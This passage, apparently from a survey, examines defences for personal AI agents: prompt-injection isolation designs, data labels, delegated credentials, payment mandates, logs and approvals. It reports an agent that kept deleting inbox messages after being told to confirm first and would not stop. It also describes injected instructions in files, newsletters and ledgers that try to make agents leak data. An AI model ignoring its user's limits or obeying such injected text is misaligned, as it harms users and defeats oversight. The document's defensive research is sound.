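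*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes *f*-secure, an early system with a similar split. A security monitor removes untrusted results before they reach the planner, which can still refer to them by number. In one example, a user asks the agent to combine her clinical notes with a file from an outside database and send the result to a doctor. The outside file contains an instruction to send everything to an attacker. The combined file is untrusted because one of its sources is, so the planner never reads it, but the agent can still send it to the doctor.

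The monitor checks each item in a result separately. If a search returns two emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, the planner can read the colleagues' emails. Wu and colleagues prove that changing the untrusted data doesn't change the probability of any sequence of steps:

```
Pr[π | q, D₁] = Pr[π | q, D₂]
```

Here π is the sequence of steps, q is the user's request, and D₁ and D₂ are two sets of data that contain the same trusted items. On a benchmark of injected instructions, attacks in their basic form succeeded against ordinary agents in 17.4% to 51.6% of cases, depending on which of four models the agent used, but none succeeded against *f*-secure. The researchers had labelled every tool result as untrusted, so the planner never saw an attack, and the result mainly confirms that the monitor worked. Costa and colleagues point out that the implementation still lets untrusted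 data affect plans indirectly.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues combined the dual-LLM pattern with code generation in CaMeL, which they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks her agent to email Ana the date of the next parents' evening, which is in the school's newsletter. Simplified, the process would be:

1. The privileged model receives the request and writes a program, without having seen the newsletter:

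```
letter = find_email("school newsletter")
date   = ask_reader("When is the parents' evening?", letter)
send_email(to="Ana", body=date)
```

2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the newsletter and attaches tags to it, which the developers call capabilities. (These are tags on data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which grant access to a file.)
3. The interpreter passes the newsletter to the quarantined model, which returns a date. The date inherits the newsletter's tags.
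4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against the policy for that tool, and blocks the call if they don't comply.

If the newsletter contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, the quarantined model might return that instruction instead of a date. Ana would then receive a strange email, but the program wouldn't forward the user's mail, because it has no line that does so and text in the newsletter can't add one.

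The tags are necessary because separating the models doesn't protect private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent whose plan is to answer a message using the user's private notes. Without tags, an injected instruction can get the quarantined model to quote the notes in its reply, which the agent then sends. If the notes are tagged as private, any reply computed from them is private too, so the monitor blocks it even when there is no attack.

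CaMeL's main drawback is that it can't complete some tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-5 because CaMeL did much worse with the newer GPT-5.6-Sol. Even with GPT-5, CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent running GPT-5.6-Sol. They also cite a 0% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that often take unexpected turns. They think this is because CaMeL can't revise its plan after seeing a result.

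Stanley and colleagues left CaMeL out of their attack tests because they would have had to put private data in the user's request, where CaMeL doesn't guarantee to protect it. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL and FIDES both report strong results on AgentDojo.

### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

CaMeL's planner has to finish its plan before any results arrive. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets its planner work step by step and hides only data that would make the conversation's label stricter. If the agent fetches an email, the planner might see its arrival time but only a variable name in place of its text.

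The planner can handle a variable in three ways. It can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, for instance to forward an email. It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the content, and the answer goes into a new variable. Or it can read the content directly, but then the conversation takes on the content's label, which restricts what the agent can do.

FIDES can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and book it for certain dates if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and returns "true" or "false", and the planner inspects only that answer. A policy can allow a true-or-false answer to influence a booking but forbid free text from doing so. Someone who plants a false review can then affect whether the agent books the hotel,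 but not which hotel it books or for which dates.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without this restriction on answers, which most of the tasks didn't need. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack:

| Agent and model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks (o1) | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
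| Ordinary agent with label checks (o1) | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with label checks (o1) | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |
| FIDES with label checks (GPT-4o) | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovers much of the performance lost to the checks, especially in Slack, and a better planner recovers more. In attack tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off, and none with the checks on. The researchers didn't count cases that AgentDojo had misjudged or that their policies allowed, such as an injection that only made the agent praise a place in its answer. FIDES doesn't try to prevent that kind of manipulation.

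Kolluri and colleagues later measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents could complete without human approval. With o3-mini, FIDES completed 50.1%, compared with 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives its planner the labels and policies, completed 59.1%.

### A buyer asks for an address

Suppose a user tells her agent to sell her keyboard and answer buyers' messages. A buyer named Daniel writes, "I'll take it. Where do I pick it up?" The agent hides his message from its planner, as FIDES does, and passes it with the user's saved address to the quarantined model to draft a reply.

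| Step | Integrity | Permitted readers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes her request | T | Anyone | Allowed |
| The agent fetches Daniel's message | U | User, Daniel | Allowed, because nothing leaves the system |
| The agent fetches the home address | T | User | Allowed, for the same reason |
| The quarantined model drafts a reply containing the address | U | User | Allowed, because the draft stays inside |
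| The planner proposes sending the draft to Daniel | Decision T, text U | User | Blocked, because Daniel isn't a permitted reader |
| The user approves giving Daniel her address | T (the address) | User, Daniel | Declassified for this reply |
| The agent sends the reply | Decision T, text U | User, Daniel | Allowed |

Under the join rule, the draft is untrusted because T ⊔ U = U, and the user is its only permitted reader because {User} ∩ {User, Daniel} = {User}. The draft would have the same label if it said only "Yes, it's still available", because the label depends only on what the model read. If the planner had left the address out of the model's input, Daniel would have been a permitted reader and the agent could have replied without asking the user.

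In the example, a message must pass the permitted-flow check before the agent can send it. Costa and colleagues used a looser rule in their AgentDojo tests, which allowed a message that passed either that check or the trusted-action check, and the trusted-action check covered only the decision to send. That rule would have let the address through, because the planner decided to reply without seeing Daniel's message. The looser rule suits a user who has asked the agent to send specific data to a specific person, but this user only asked it to answer messages.

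A blanket permission such as Robb's "always allow" could defeat the labels by declassifying the address for every buyer. FIDES also treats the user's request as public by default (first row of the table), so if the user had included her minimum price in the request, the label wouldn't have stopped the agent from telling Daniel.

### GAAP: the model provider as an adversary

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the planner's model is trustworthy as long as it sees only trusted text. GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), by Stanley and colleagues, drops this assumption. It assumes that an adversary can read everything the model receives and control everything the model produces, which covers a dishonest model provider as well as prompt injection. GAAP can run on the user's own computer, where it treats the provider like any other outside party that needs permission to receive data.

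In their main example, a user asks her agent to check her in for a flight:

1. She refers to private data by name, such as "my date of birth", and leaves out the date itself. GAAP doesn't protect anything she types into the request.
2. The model receives the names of her stored data but not the values. It writes a plan in a small language that consists only of tool calls and if-statements.
3. GAAP's interpreter runs the plan on her computer and fills in the values. It tracks which private items each result depends on, including results that depend on them only through an if-statement.
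4. Before each call, GAAP checks whether she has allowed each item to go to that recipient. If she hasn't decided yet, it asks her and remembers the answer, unless she allows the disclosure only once.
5. GAAP logs what the airline received. If she later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP recognises that the confirmation may contain her passport number and checks whether the friend may have it.

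To check who receives the user's data, a system needs a description of where each tool sends data and what it can return. Sending an email, for example, discloses its text to the mail provider as well as to the recipient. A food-ordering service might return the list of dishes but never the password. Stanley and colleagues expect volunteers to write and review these descriptions publicly. If a service has no description, GAAP treats it as able to return anything it has ever received.

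GAAP can't hide data that the model itself has to read. If the user wants a summary of an email and the model runs on the provider's servers, she has to allow the provider to see that email.

In tests using GPT-5.6-Sol, GAAP blocked all seven attacks on each of 20 tasks. Five of the seven succeeded on at least one task against Conseca, and five did so against an agent with a model reviewer. GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent and did 10% worse on AgentDyn, assuming that the user approved every disclosure. It took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28, and running the two benchmarks cost 2.9 times as much.

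GAAP protects confidentiality but not integrity. An injected instruction could still make the agent cancel the flight, as long as the cancellation disclosed only data the user had allowed the airline to have.

### AirGapAgent: withholding data from the start

An agent can't leak data it never receives. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) applies contextual integrity by splitting the agent into two models. The first, the minimiser, receives the user's task and all the user's data, and selects only the data that fits the task. The second talks to the outside party and sees only that selection. The minimiser never receives messages from the outside party, so the outside party can't persuade it to release more. If the outside party has a good reason to request other data, the second model can refer the request to the user.

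AirGapAgent is designed to resist context hijacking, in which the outside party changes the apparent situation so that sharing data seems appropriate. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the outside party announces an alien invasion and asks for the user's age to help save the Earth. An ordinary agent using Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the data it should not share when the questions were plain, but only 45% under attack. AirGapAgent withheld 97% in both cases. Under attack, it answered 87% of appropriate questions, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent. With GPT-4, AirGapAgent raised the share of such data withheld under attack from 31% to 87%.

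These tests used made-up profiles with up to 26 fields, such as age and allergies, and another model judged which fields suited each task. A real mailbox is much harder to sort. The minimiser also needs a precise task description. When it received only a general area, such as "schedule", it withheld 69% of the inappropriate data, down from 97%, even without an attack.

AirGapAgent selects data to suit a task, but it doesn't determine when during the task to share it. For a keyboard sale, the minimiser might well include the seller's address, because buyers need to know where to collect the item. The second model could then give the address to the first person who asked.

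### Labels that spread

If an agent reads a confidential letter, everything it writes later in the same conversation may carry the letter's label, even a message about lunch. Researchers call this label creep, and it may eventually leave the agent unable to send anything to anyone.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measures label creep in simulated agent systems that differ in size, structure and distribution of tools. These differences strongly affected how far labels spread, but no design fully prevented the loss of usefulness. The paper concludes that the systems also need declassification.

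Hiding data in variables slows label creep because the planner's label doesn't change until it inspects a variable. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. If the confidential letter had no influence on the message about lunch, the new version doesn't carry the letter's label. GAAP's developers found that label creep caused none of the failures in their own 20 tasks, but a personal agent may run for months and accumulate far more data.

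### Plans that depend on untrusted text

Some tasks, such as carrying out a to-do list, require an agent to choose its actions based on data it retrieves, while others, such as forwarding an email, don't. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks this way and found that the right sequence of actions depends on retrieved data in 5% of the workspace tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because an agent that follows payment instructions in a file could also follow malicious ones.

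One option is to write a plan with a branch for every foreseeable result. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An attacker can't add steps to such a plan, but may be able to influence which branch the agent takes. For example, misleading content on the screen can send the agent down a branch that leads to a malicious website. The researchers call this branch steering.

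Plans written in advance can also go wrong without an attack. In one of Stanley and colleagues' tests, a plan included an instruction never to repeat a checkout, presumably to avoid paying twice. The shop then required a one-time code and another attempt, but the agent didn't try again. GAAP can write a new plan partway through a task, but the instructions for that plan came from the old one, which didn't account for the code.

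The user could instead endorse a particular to-do list and let the agent follow it. Her endorsement then determines what the agent may do, so she has to read the list carefully enough to notice an item that doesn't belong.

### Leaks through choices and timing

A user might tell her agent, "If my test result is positive, cancel dinner with Ana." If Ana knows about the test and the instruction, she can infer from the cancellation that the result was positive, even though the cancellation contains no text from the result.

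FIDES doesn't prevent this because it enforces only explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms but not what an observer can infer from its choice of actions. The stricter standard, noninterference, requires that secret data not affect anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could make almost no further calls with visible effects. Theorists have also proved that monitoring a program as it runs can't enforce information flow exactly.

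CaMeL's strict mode and GAAP take an intermediate approach by also labeling results that depend on private data only through a decision in the program. In GAAP, everything between an if-statement and the point where its branches rejoin carries the labels of the data the condition checks. The cancellation to Ana would carry the test result's label, so GAAP would check whether she is allowed to receive that information. If GAAP blocks a call, the error it returns carries the same labels, so an attacker can't use the refusal as a signal.

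Timing is harder to control. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover how long an action takes or how much data crosses the network, and GAAP doesn't hide when the user makes requests. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) argues that an agent's legitimate actions on websites can also expose private facts, even when the agent sends no sensitive data, and that information-flow controls have difficulty detecting this.

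### Who assigns the labels?

All these guarantees assume that the labels are right. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues labeled each email as readable only by its sender and recipients. This rule would keep the landlord from learning what the friend wrote in confidence, that she was about to lose her job, because the landlord wasn't on the email. But it would also keep a public announcement the user received by email from anyone who wasn't on that email.

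For integrity, they marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. This gives a clear baseline, but it means they chose the labels knowing where the attacks would be. A real system has to label data without that knowledge. If it trusts calendar titles and an attacker sends an invitation with an instruction in the title, the instruction enters the planner with a trusted label and the trusted-action check won't catch it. Trusting colleagues' emails carries a similar risk if someone takes over a colleague's account.

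Few users will label thousands of emails by hand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that labeling is least burdensome when the system proposes labels and a person checks them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) suggests inferring labels from contact lists or existing access settings, or letting the person the data describes register the labels. A shared document's access list is a natural source of labels, but it may include people the owner has forgotten about.

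Even a correct list of readers leaves out the transmission principle, the condition under which data may be shared. For example, a seller may want a buyer to get her address only after they have agreed on a pickup. The system therefore also needs a rule for when to change the label and a way to verify that the condition has been met.

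## How can other parties verify whom an agent acts for and what it may do?

Permission checks and labels work on the user's side, where a shop or a bank can't inspect them. When a shop receives a request from a customer's account, it has to decide whether to accept it. If the purchase turns out to be a mistake, someone has to establish whether the user, her agent or a thief made it. Delegation helps with both problems by giving the agent limited authority that other parties can check. Delegation implements accountability when it is combined with a reliable record of what the agent did. It also implements part of interruptibility, because the user can withdraw the authority.

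### Logging in as the user

The easiest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the password. Individuals and companies now commonly do this, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The service then can't distinguish the agent from the user, so it records all the agent's actions as hers and can't give the agent fewer powers than she has. To shut the agent out, she has to change her password, which also affects every other program that uses it.

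Giving the agent its own access key solves only part of this problem. Many keys stay valid for a long time, give access to the whole service and work for anyone who obtains a copy. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A company can issue separate identities to its own agents, but an online shop has no control over the agents its customers use. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that tie an agent to its user. NIST expects password sharing to spread unless the secure method is also easy to use.

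### Delegated access step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets out what a service should be able to verify instead: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for specific actions. OAuth can already convey much of this. Suppose a user's agent needs to add an event to her calendar:

1. The user logs in to the calendar service herself and approves the scope the agent needs.
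2. The service issues a token, which in simplified form contains:

```
subject:   the user
actor:     her personal agent
audience:  the calendar service
scope:     create events
expires:   in ten minutes
```

3. The agent's software sends the token with its request. The model doesn't need to see it.
4. The service checks that the token is genuine, meant for this service and still valid, and that its scope covers the request. It then records that the agent created the event on the user's behalf.
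5. If a sub-agent has to do the work, the agent's software exchanges the token for another one, which lists the sub-agent as the current actor and the personal agent as an earlier one.

The fields for actors come from an OAuth extension called Token Exchange. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, combines Token Exchange with a second extension, DPoP, which makes stolen tokens harder to use. DPoP ties a token to a secret key that stays with the agent's software, and each request must include fresh proof that the sender holds the key.

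That proof covers a request's web address and type but not its contents. A proof for "place an order at this shop" is equally valid for one pair of shoes and for ten. The agent's software therefore has to finalize the complete request before checking it, and then send it unchanged.

### Why a sub-agent's authority may only shrink

A sub-agent should never receive more authority than the agent that recruits it. Wei and Xiong define this condition for their grants, which list permitted effects. A new grant γ′ is acceptable under an existing grant γ if:

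```
C′ ⊆ C     it permits no additional effects
O ⊆ O′     it keeps every requirement, such as an approval
X ⊆ X′     it keeps every limit on which sources may settle open choices
Δ′ ⇒ Δ     it is valid only when the old grant is, for example before expiry
```

If each step in a chain satisfies these conditions, so does the whole chain. The last sub-agent can't do anything the user's original grant ruled out, provided that an enforcement point checks every call against the grant.

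OAuth's Token Exchange can produce a token with narrower permissions but doesn't guarantee one, because the server that issues tokens decides what goes into them. Some newer credentials use cryptography to guarantee that further delegation can't expand the permissions, according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

A user's limits can still be lost when permission passes from one system to another. In one of Wei and Xiong's examples, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The credential records this as permission to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so no system enforces the restriction to Alice.

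Current practice falls well short of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication. In the same study, all 119 tested servers that used OAuth had at least one authentication flaw. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, lets an agent present a signed description of who it claims to be, but this doesn't limit the authority another agent passes to it. An extension called cA2A verifies each link in a delegation chain in about 0.22 milliseconds, so verification time is not the obstacle.

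### Authority for one task

In Cloudflare's model, an agent receives a credential for a single task, and the credential expires when the task ends. Someone first approves a template for that kind of task. When a task starts, the system grants only permissions that are in the template and that the user and the agent service both hold. It then applies any restrictions set by the owner of the data. The agent can't add to its permissions during the task.

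The policy also lists events, such as reading confidential records, after which the agent loses particular powers for the rest of the task. In Silverlock's example, a company's agent compares a payment processor's report with the company's ledgers. The agent may contact the processor's support desk only until it fetches the report. It then reads an injected instruction in a ledger to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, and the system blocks the call. Even a human supervisor can't restore contact with the support desk without authorising a new task. This would also protect a personal agent that has just read a medical letter, but a policy that removed powers too readily would cause the same difficulties as label creep.

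The model assumes an agent serves one person at a time. A couple who share an agent may have different rights to each other's information. If the agent summarises a conversation using an email that only one of them may read, it has to work out what it can tell the other. A token that names both people doesn't help, because the summary doesn't show which parts came from the email. Silverlock considers this unsolved and suggests separating the agent's work for each person or limiting the agent to information both may see.

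NIST is still deciding what to recommend. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking how an agent can prove its authority to take a specific action, how to link that action to a person's approval, and how to revoke an agent's keys. The proposed project focuses on agents inside companies and leaves individuals' agents for possible later work.

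The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk. The centre has since released a summary of the responses and now takes comments continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE; "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. A second blog post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The demonstration project is still being planned.

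### Buying running shoes

An OAuth scope such as "place orders" is too broad for a single purchase. A payment mandate, which is a signed statement of what the user has authorised, is more specific. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates. The protocol links a mandate to the contents of a transaction with a hash, a short code that is computed from the contents and changes if anyone alters them. It also ties the mandate to a cryptographic key and returns a receipt.

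Suppose that on Monday 7 December a user tells her agent to buy "running shoes, at most 150 dollars, this week". A mandate along these lines might contain the following (the field names are illustrative):

```
purchase:     one pair of running shoes
total:        at most $150, including tax and delivery
valid until:  Sunday 13 December 2026, 23:59
uses:         1
agent's key:  K
signature:    the user's
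```

1. The agent's software drafts the mandate. The user reads it on an approval screen that the agent can't control, and signs it with a key stored on her phone.
2. The agent finds a pair for $139. Sales tax of 8% brings the total to $150.12, which is over the limit. If the mandate had limited only the listed price, this purchase would have been acceptable. The agent keeps looking and finds a pair for $132, or $142.56 with tax and free delivery.
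3. The shop sends a signed offer stating the model, size, total, delivery address and return terms. The agent's software computes a hash of the offer and signs it with key K, which shows that this agent accepted these exact terms.
4. The payment provider checks both signatures, the total, the expiry date and whether anyone has already used the mandate. It then marks the mandate as used, charges the card and issues a receipt.

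Code can check the total reliably, but it has to rely on the shop's description to establish that the product is a running shoe. A single-use limit has the same problem as a shared budget, because two copies of the agent could present the mandate to two payment providers at once. *Provable Authority* cites a proposal by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2 for this reason. The design in *Provable Authority*, like Wei and Xiong's, reserves the money first.

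The shoes arrive on Friday, and the user is unhappy with them. How much the documents help depends on her complaint:

| Complaint | What the documents show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The shop charged $162.56 | The charge exceeds both the signed offer and the mandate | Whether the shop or the payment provider made the error |
| She never ordered any shoes | Her key signed the mandate | Whether someone else used her phone |
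| They are trail shoes, and she runs on roads | The mandate allowed any running shoes | Whether the agent should have asked |
| They are the wrong size | The agent accepted an offer for that size | Whether the agent had her correct size |

The first complaint is easy to settle because two parties signed the numbers it depends on. The last two are about how carefully the agent acted, since it stayed within its mandate in both. A signature also can't prove that the user understood what she signed. If Robb's "always allow" had been signed, the signature would have confirmed that he granted the permission, which he doesn't dispute, but not what he thought it covered. Even when the facts are clear, consumer law and the card network's rules determine who pays.

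### What a record has to contain

The mandate and receipt cover the payment, but many of an agent's actions produce neither, so investigators depend on the agent's log for those. A log entry that reads "user bought shoes" doesn't help, because it combines the user's decision with the agent's action. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions have asked for logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

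In Cloudflare's model, each record identifies the task, the person who started it, the agent or sub-agent that acted, the operation and the data or recipient involved. It also includes the decision, the outcome and the component that checked the action. The record distinguishes reading from changing or deleting, because an agent that has read ten thousand emails poses a different problem from one that has deleted them. A complete record of the shoe order would also refer to the signed mandate, so that an investigator could trace the order to the user's approval.

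These records have to come from the enforcement points. The model's own account is poor evidence because injected text can influence both what the model does and what it reports. But an enforcement point can record only what passes through it, so an agent that finds another route may act without being recorded.

### How tampering is detected

Whoever runs the log may also have a reason to change it. Silverlock leaves protection against this to the storage system. The usual method is a hash chain, which includes the hash of each entry in the calculation of the next. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the hash function, then:

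```
h₁ = H(r₁)
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)
```

If someone changes the third record, h₃ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, so the system regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as the user's phone or an independent service. Anyone can then recompute the chain and compare the result with the outside copy.

A hash chain reveals changes made after that copy left the system, but not false entries or actions that nobody logged. The shop, the payment provider and the user each hold signed documents about the shoes, so a false entry in one party's records would probably conflict with the documents the others hold.

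### How far revocation reaches

If the user changes her mind on Tuesday, before the agent has found any shoes, she can revoke the mandate. The payment provider will refuse the mandate if it checks for revocations before charging her card. But many services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. A ten-minute token will work for at most ten minutes after it is revoked, but revoking a token that lasts a year may have little effect.

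Revocation also has to reach the sub-agents, and a sub-agent may have authority from more than one source. If two members of a household both authorise the same shopping agent, either should be able to withdraw without cutting off the other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that handles this by treating delegations as links in a graph. Removing a link ends an agent's access only if no other valid path leads to that agent.

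By Thursday, the agent has bought the shoes. Revoking its authority prevents another purchase but doesn't cancel this one, which the user can undo only under the shop's return terms. The shop also has her name, address and shoe size. She can't take these back, so what happens to them depends on what the shop is willing or legally obliged to do.

### Privacy preferences that travel with the data

An agent can at least tell each recipient what the user permits. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) concludes that such preferences need both a standard protocol to express them and a law that makes recipients honour them.

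This argument draws on earlier attempts to protect privacy on the web. P3P, a web standard from 2002, let sites declare their data practices in a browser-readable form, and Do Not Track let browsers ask sites not to track the user. Both failed because nobody enforced them. A newer browser signal, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in California, where consumers can use it to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions over it, and compliance is slowly improving.

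Privacy preference signals are harder to deliver through agents than through browsers. A browser can attach a preference to every request it sends, but an agent may pass data to a travel agent, which passes it to a hotel's agent that the user has never heard of. Neither MCP nor A2A has a field for privacy preferences. Kochar and colleagues put the signal in a general-purpose field in each protocol and built eight prototypes. In a travel-planning prototype, every agent in the chain received the preference, the system kept nothing about the trip after the conversation, and the user got the same itinerary as without the signal.

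An October 2026 audit examined the documented settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Users could opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising in only 14 of the 29 products to which this applied. They could opt out of analytics or product improvement in 7 of 29, and refuse review of their data by the company's staff or contractors in 6 of 30. The documentation gave the default for only 40% of the settings. The audit didn't test whether the settings work as described.

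Users usually can't check this either. If an agent runs on the user's computer, she can look for data it should have deleted, but if it runs in the cloud, she has to trust the company. A legal duty helps because regulators can demand evidence that she can't obtain herself, although they would also have difficulty tracing a signal through several companies' agents.

### The privacy cost of identification

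Identifying agents also creates new information about their users. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone needs to identify agents and how identification affects the people they act for. A pharmacy, a bookshop and a political website could combine their records of one person if that person's agent gave all three the same identifier. A complete log of the agent's actions would reveal even more, because it would include everything the agent looked up.

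In another of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, these records build up with the agent's provider. An agent researched a phone by querying eight technology publishers. With the user's privacy preference switched on, the publishers that honoured it stopped logging the queries. But the preference barely changed the provider's log, which still showed the publishers the agent had contacted, the order in which it contacted them and the questions it asked.

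Kochar and colleagues would let a company keep a record of an agent's actions only as long as the task requires, unless the user chooses otherwise or the law demands it. This conflicts with accountability, because disputes often start after a task is over. If the shopping agent's provider deleted the agent's log when the shoes were delivered, nobody could later find out why the agent had chosen trail shoes. Keeping the detailed log on the user's device would reduce the conflict, if an outside party held the latest hash so that others could trust the log. The shop and payment provider would need to keep only the documents for the sale.

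Services can also manage with less identification than the 2025 definition of authenticated delegation suggests. A website that publishes opening hours doesn't need to identify the user whose agent reads them. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already allows each service to receive a different identifier for the same person, which makes records harder to combine. This helps less with purchases, because a delivery address and a card number identify the buyer anyway. But purchases also give the shop the strongest reason to ask for proof of authority, and are where the user is most likely to need a record later.

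## When should an agent ask its user, and how well does asking work?

Many of the designs so far leave some decisions to the user. Progent requires the user's approval before it widens an agent's permissions, GAAP requires it before sending private data to a new recipient, and a payment mandate requires the user's signature. These systems implement the principle of consent through approval. Their security claims generally assume that the user reads each request and refuses the bad ones, and that the agent then does exactly what the user approved.

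### What makes an approval binding

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, so nothing enforced it.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares an approval to the code a bank sends to a customer's phone. An approval protects the user only if someone who controls the agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows. Asking for a "yes" in a chat fails this test if other people can write in the chat. In one red-team exercise the paper cites, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and the outsider who had requested the reset answered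 both times. European payment rules already impose the second condition on remote payments, where the authorisation code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called ASU (Agent Step-Up). Suppose an agent wants to pay a plumber $60:

1. The agent sends the proposed payment to a gateway on a separate machine, which stores the payment and computes a hash of it.
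2. The gateway creates an approval screen from the stored payment and shows it on the user's phone. The agent can add an explanation, but the screen labels it as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, her phone signs a code computed from the hash and a number that works only once. The approval also has an expiry time.
4. The gateway makes the stored payment once. If the agent submits different details under the same approval, the hashes don't match and the gateway refuses.

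The gateway writes the screen because an agent's own description can leave things out. In one test, 15 language models were asked to approve or refuse an email addressed to the user's boss and an unknown address. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, which didn't mention the unknown address, and all 15 refused when they saw the gateway's screen. Across all the attacks tested, the gateway's screen raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%, although they also refused 16% of harmless requests. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test the screens on people.

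An approval can also match the action but be out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on, such as the contents of a script, had changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a company that blocklists a vendor after someone has approved an update to the vendor's invoice. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call when it requests approval and later executes the saved copy. This keeps the call's details from changing, but the system would still update the blocklisted vendor's invoice unless it checked again whether the update was allowed.

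Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval in the same uninterruptible step that carries out the action. The check has to find one approval that is valid in every respect. Suppose a user approves sending version 7 of a contract, edits it, approves version 8 and then withdraws the second approval. If the system checks separately for an approval that is still in force and an approval that names the current version, the first approval passes one check and the second passes the other, so the system sends version 8 without the user's consent.

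The model can't be relied on to notice that an approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested five models, and when they weren't notified of the lapse, all five usually took the unauthorised action, even when they could have looked up the change. The added checks took less than a millisecond on average.

Common developer tools often lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent frameworks and could test binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the approved action fixed, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval. None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited how many requests an agent could make in one run.

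### How readily people approve

Even if an approval is binding, the user may approve something harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on this problem. A 2012 study found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions that phone apps requested at installation. A 2010 study found that people tended to automatically accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. But a 2013 study found that how well security warnings worked depended strongly on their design, so a better prompt can help.

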